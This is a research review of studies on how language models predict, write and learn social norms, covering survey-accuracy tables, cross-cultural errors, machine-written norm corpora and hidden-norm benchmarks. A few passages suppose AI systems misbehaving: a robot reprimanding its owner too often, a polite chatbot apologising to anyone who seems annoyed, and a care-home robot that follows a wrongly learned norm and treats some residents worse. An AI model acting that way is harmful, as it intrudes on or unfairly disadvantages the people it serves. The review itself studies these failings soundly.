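The best evidence for this view is in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. The researchers combined 37 behaviours, such as flirting and whistling, with 15 situations, such as a bus and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), giving about 40 ratings per scenario. Four models then each estimated the average American rating for every scenario five times. The table shows how far each model's estimates were from the true averages, and the share of participants whose own ratings were further away.

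| Model | Average error (in points) | Participants it beat | Participants it beat when rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison favours the models, because they estimated the average while people gave their own opinions. Someone who hates whistling counts as inaccurate even if they know most people don't mind it. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed this advantage by having 320 people estimate the averages too. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if every behaviour were either right or wrong.

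This casts doubt on the anticipated-agreement labels in Social Chemistry 101, which rely on the kind of guess that individuals made badly. A current model would probably make these guesses more accurately than a typical crowd worker.

But the follow-up also found that combining people's and models' estimates worked better than using either alone, so a crowd still adds information that the models lack, provided enough people answer each question. Averaging people's estimates removes much of the error because different people make different mistakes, whereas averaging several models' estimates hardly helps because their mistakes are similar.

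The models' shared mistakes tend to involve situations that change the usual judgment of a behaviour. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. The participants probably had hymns and prayers in mind, while the model's estimate probably reflects reading a novel. Mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema, but all four models rated mumbling at the movies below 2, while people rated it 4.00. NormBank asked its workers to write down exceptions of this sort.

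### Other countries and other people's reactions

The models' accuracy about Americans doesn't carry over to differences between countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the results of the survey of 15 behaviours in 90 societies. Their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings, and the models often misjudged which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be perfect.

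The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more about cultural differences in behaviour they find vulgar. Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when asked in Arabic. When the question named no country, three of the four models gave estimates closest to their estimates for the United States.

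The survey is an imperfect standard because about 70% of its participants were students and the samples weren't nationally representative. This probably doesn't explain the result, because asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its accuracy. A builder who wants norms from 90 countries therefore still has to ask people in those countries.

Models also mispredict what happens after someone breaks a norm. Rai and colleagues found that models predicted more intervention and punishment than people did, and that the models' answers varied less. A robot that relied on these predictions would probably comment on its owner's manners too often.

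### Norms written by machines

Researchers have also used models to write norm collections. NormSage, a 2023 system, prompts a language model to state the norms behind real conversations, such as negotiations and casual chats, and then to check the norms it has written. Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Cultural Norm Base* that this requires suitable conversations, which may not exist for every culture or topic.

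They replaced the conversations with frames, which are short descriptions made from ten social factors, including culture, place, topic, and the speakers' ages and relationship. A frame might describe an elderly customer and a young shop assistant in India. After a classifier removed implausible combinations, ChatGPT wrote norms for the remaining 28,804 frames. Software deleted near-duplicates, and ChatGPT judged whether each norm was valid. The result was 155,929 norms from six cultures, almost exactly as many as in NormBank.

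Crowdworkers from each culture rated 200 of that culture's norms on a scale from 1 to 5. Correctness averaged 3.83, with Canadian norms highest at 4.05 and British norms lowest at 3.16. Pham and colleagues conclude that the British norms need improvement, but different people rated each culture, so the British raters may simply have been stricter. These scores can't be compared directly with NormBank's 55% for correctness, because that figure measured majority agreement. ChatGPT ignored many details in the frames, so its norms were often too general.

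Having a model check its own norms is a weak safeguard. If a model wrongly classifies reading in church as rude, it will probably write a norm against it and then approve that norm. A different model is a somewhat better checker, but the models that estimated American ratings often made the same mistakes as one another. A small panel of local people would be more likely to catch such errors.

Models are much cheaper than crowdworkers, though. If NormBank's workers earned the 18-cent bonus for every condition after the first in each norm, the bonuses alone came to about $45,000. Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) spent $966 on all the model calls for the 6,000 simulated group chats in *SCENE*, which produced far more text than 156,000 one-sentence norms. It therefore makes sense to have models write the first draft and spend the money on people who can correct it. Strong models need little preparation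 for this. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, wrote norms for the NORMCRAFT experiment without any norm training.

### Norms that no list contains

Knowing what most people think doesn't tell a newcomer what a particular group expects. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn norms they can't have met in training. They put a small model, Gemma-3 4B, into a debate about difficult exam questions with two copies of GPT-5 Nano. The two established members followed a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as including a dagger symbol in every message or replacing "therefore" with "plok". If the newcomer broke the norm, the established members replied "No response." and withheld their reasoning. Seeing that reasoning helped the newcomer answer the questions, so it had a practical reason to follow the norm.

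A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norms, even when the researchers used a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. Its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues then added a normative module, a separate component that edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- **Direct Edit** rewrites the message to resemble the established members' messages. It never states a rule.
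- **Infer + Edit** first writes a description of the rule, then edits the message to follow it.
- **Contrastive** also writes a description, but compares accepted messages with ones that the members refused to answer.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps written guesses about what each member believes the norm is, and revises them after every debate.

Direct Edit worked best overall, following the norm 61.4% of the time, but it leaves no written rule for people to read. Infer + Edit writes the rule down first, and its success depended heavily on the model, ranging from 5.9% with Qwen3 8B and 11.9% with GPT-5 Nano to 63.3% with Gemma 4 31B. A wrong description spoils every later edit, and weaker models apparently wrote many wrong descriptions. The Gemma 4 result suggests that a good enough model can write a rule down without losing much accuracy.

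Tiny differences between norms also affected success rates. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62.0% of the time when the norm required it, but followed the equivalent norm for "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. Norms that required an exact number of words or paragraphs had an average success rate of about 17%.

In another experiment, the established members had personal habits that nobody enforced, and the modules copied these along with the norm. One written description required four things in every message, but only one was the real norm. The copying continued even when the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the members wasteful habits, such as opening with a sonnet. With Gemma 4, both norm-following and accuracy on the exam questions fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but less when copying has a drawback.

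One advantage of writing the rule down is that a member of the group could read the bad description and delete the three unnecessary requirements. With Direct Edit, they could only keep correcting messages.

### Learning without being told off

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in a world with more varied norms. A newcomer moves around a simple grid representing a place such as a café and has to reach two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. There are six to ten agents in total, all subject to a hidden norm. The 50 norms cover where agents may go, how they may move, how they queue and who may use which seats or doors. A red cross marks anyone who breaks the norm, including the newcomer.

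The newcomer has 200 steps to learn, during which it writes down what it thinks the norm is. It then carries its final written belief into new episodes, where it can no longer learn. It succeeds only if it reaches both goals without breaking the norm. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Newcomer | Success, familiar layout | Success, new layout | Goals reached, familiar layout |
|---|---|---|---|
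| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3 | 4.0 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |

The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm once somebody had written it down. It mainly struggled to work out what the norm was. People scored 88%, but this figure uses the best performance observed on each of 25 norms, so it shows that the tasks are possible, not how well a typical person does.

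The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave properly. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it mustn't come within six squares of anyone from a different social group. It saw other agents make 173 moves that contradicted this belief and went unpunished, but revised the belief only when its own move was penalised. Most human participants, by contrast, said they relied mainly on watching others or on both kinds of evidence. This matters for household robots, because a robot that learns only from its own mistakes has to disturb people, for example by waking the neighbours, before it can learn the norm.

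Part of this weakness may come from the experiment's design. The models kept a permanent record of violations but could see only the last ten steps of ordinary behaviour, so they soon lost sight of most evidence of what was allowed. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the case of the 173 moves, the models would still have seen around 30 contradictory moves at a time, which should have been enough to raise doubts.

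NormGym's results on copying are more encouraging than those in *Reading the Room*. Li and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the eight norms it had learned perfectly, this time giving all the other agents an unrelated, unenforced habit. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight and never treated the habit as the norm. These were its easiest norms, but the result is evidence that indiscriminate copying isn't a fixed limit of language models.

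Training helped only slightly. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same kind. The best method, which taught it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions, raised the model's success rate from zero to 13.7%. The model still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

### Hidden norms in group chats

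Jacniacki and Bilski used more natural norms in their group-chat benchmark. In one example, students react to exam results, and the hidden norm is to answer bad news with a dark joke instead of sympathy. The model being tested joins as a newcomer, and other models play the group's members. They respond when the newcomer breaks the norm, perhaps by objecting directly or by mocking the newcomer.

The researchers ran 1,000 chats for each of six models and measured how often the newcomer apologised or changed its behaviour after such a response. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 84.3% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.7%. The four open models ranged from 57.6% for Mistral Medium 3.1 to 71.9% for Gemma 3. Models reacted to direct criticism more often than to mockery. A high score doesn't necessarily mean the model understood the norm, since a polite chatbot may apologise to anyone who seems annoyed.

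A second measure tests learning more directly. If a model learns by watching, then the more examples of a norm it sees before its first mistake, the less often it should break the norm afterward. The correlation between the two was −0.33 for Claude, −0.24 for Gemini, and about zero for the others. The near-zero results for the weaker models count against an explanation that involves no learning, which is that some norms already suit a model's habits. Such norms would produce both a late first mistake and few later ones, but they should have done so in the weaker models too.

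The models clearly tended toward informal address. They followed the norm 99.3% of the time when the group used informal address, but only 64.3% when it used formal address. Someone who tested a model only in informal groups would have greatly overestimated its ability to adapt to a group's norms.

Part of the problem is that models often miss local norms unless prompted to look for them. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) gave eight models 38 chats whose members demonstrated a hidden norm, then had each model write the next message. Without a hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the norm in 36.8% of chats and Claude Fable 5 in 47.4%. When the prompt mentioned a possible local pattern or norm without stating it, their scores rose to 84.2% and 81.6%. The hint made little difference to GPT-5.5 and lowered Mistral's score by 10.5 points. Gemini's result needs some caution because a Gemini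 model also judged the answers, but the gain is too large to dismiss.

### From a fixed list to a growing one

No corpus could have contained the norm about "plok" or recorded which students prefer dark jokes. More crowdworkers wouldn't solve this, because new groups keep forming and old ones change their habits. The corpus format is still useful, though. In NormGym, an agent carried only its written belief from learning to testing, and that belief works much like a rule of thumb that applies in only one place.

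A household robot could therefore rely on its model for common manners and keep a short list of local norms. After a complaint, it might add "In this flat, nobody runs the blender before 7". The residents could correct that entry or add others. Telling the robot a norm is far more reliable than waiting for it to learn, since GPT-5.6 Sol's success in NormGym roughly doubled when it was told the norms.

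The residents would have to read the list from time to time. A care-home robot that followed a norm against going near people from another social group would treat some residents worse than others for no reason. This might look like ordinary caution to someone watching the robot, but anyone could see what was wrong if the norm were written in a list.

### Corpora as tests

Researchers now use the older corpora largely to test what models have already learned, and they write new collections for the same purpose, as Abrams and colleagues did with SNIC. But a corpus is a poor test for a model that judges common norms better than the typical worker who labelled it, because when the model's answer differs from a single worker's label, the label may be wrong. The 400 rules of thumb with 50 labels each are much more suitable. Social Chemistry 101 has also been public since 2020, so current models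 may have been trained on it.

Fixed labels also can't show whether a model gives good advice in its own words. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which three guests discuss listeners' problems. In one, a woman asks what to do after learning that her partner has been meeting his ex-girlfriend without telling her.

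A language model extracts every course of action that the panel and the chatbot recommend or advise against, and a second model matches the equivalent ones. The researchers then calculate two scores:

stated agreement = matches with the same verdict ÷ all the actions that either side mentioned

explicit agreement = matches with the same verdict ÷ all matches

For example, suppose the panel mentions eight actions and the chatbot four. Three match, and the two sides agree about two of these. Stated agreement is 2 ÷ 12, or 17%, and explicit agreement is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. Stated agreement counts each matched action twice in the denominator, so two identical answers would normally score only 50%.

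Mistral Small 3.2, which has only 24 billion parameters, agreed with the panels more than the five other models did, including GPT-5. It may not give the best advice, because a chatbot's stated agreement score falls with every sensible suggestion that the panel didn't mention. Agreement was higher on conflicts with neighbours and on shared living arrangements, the kinds of situation in which the blender norm applies. The panels are also biased. Kostiuk and colleagues note that guests on a public broadcast may avoid controversial opinions, and that the producers may choose dilemmas for their entertainment value.
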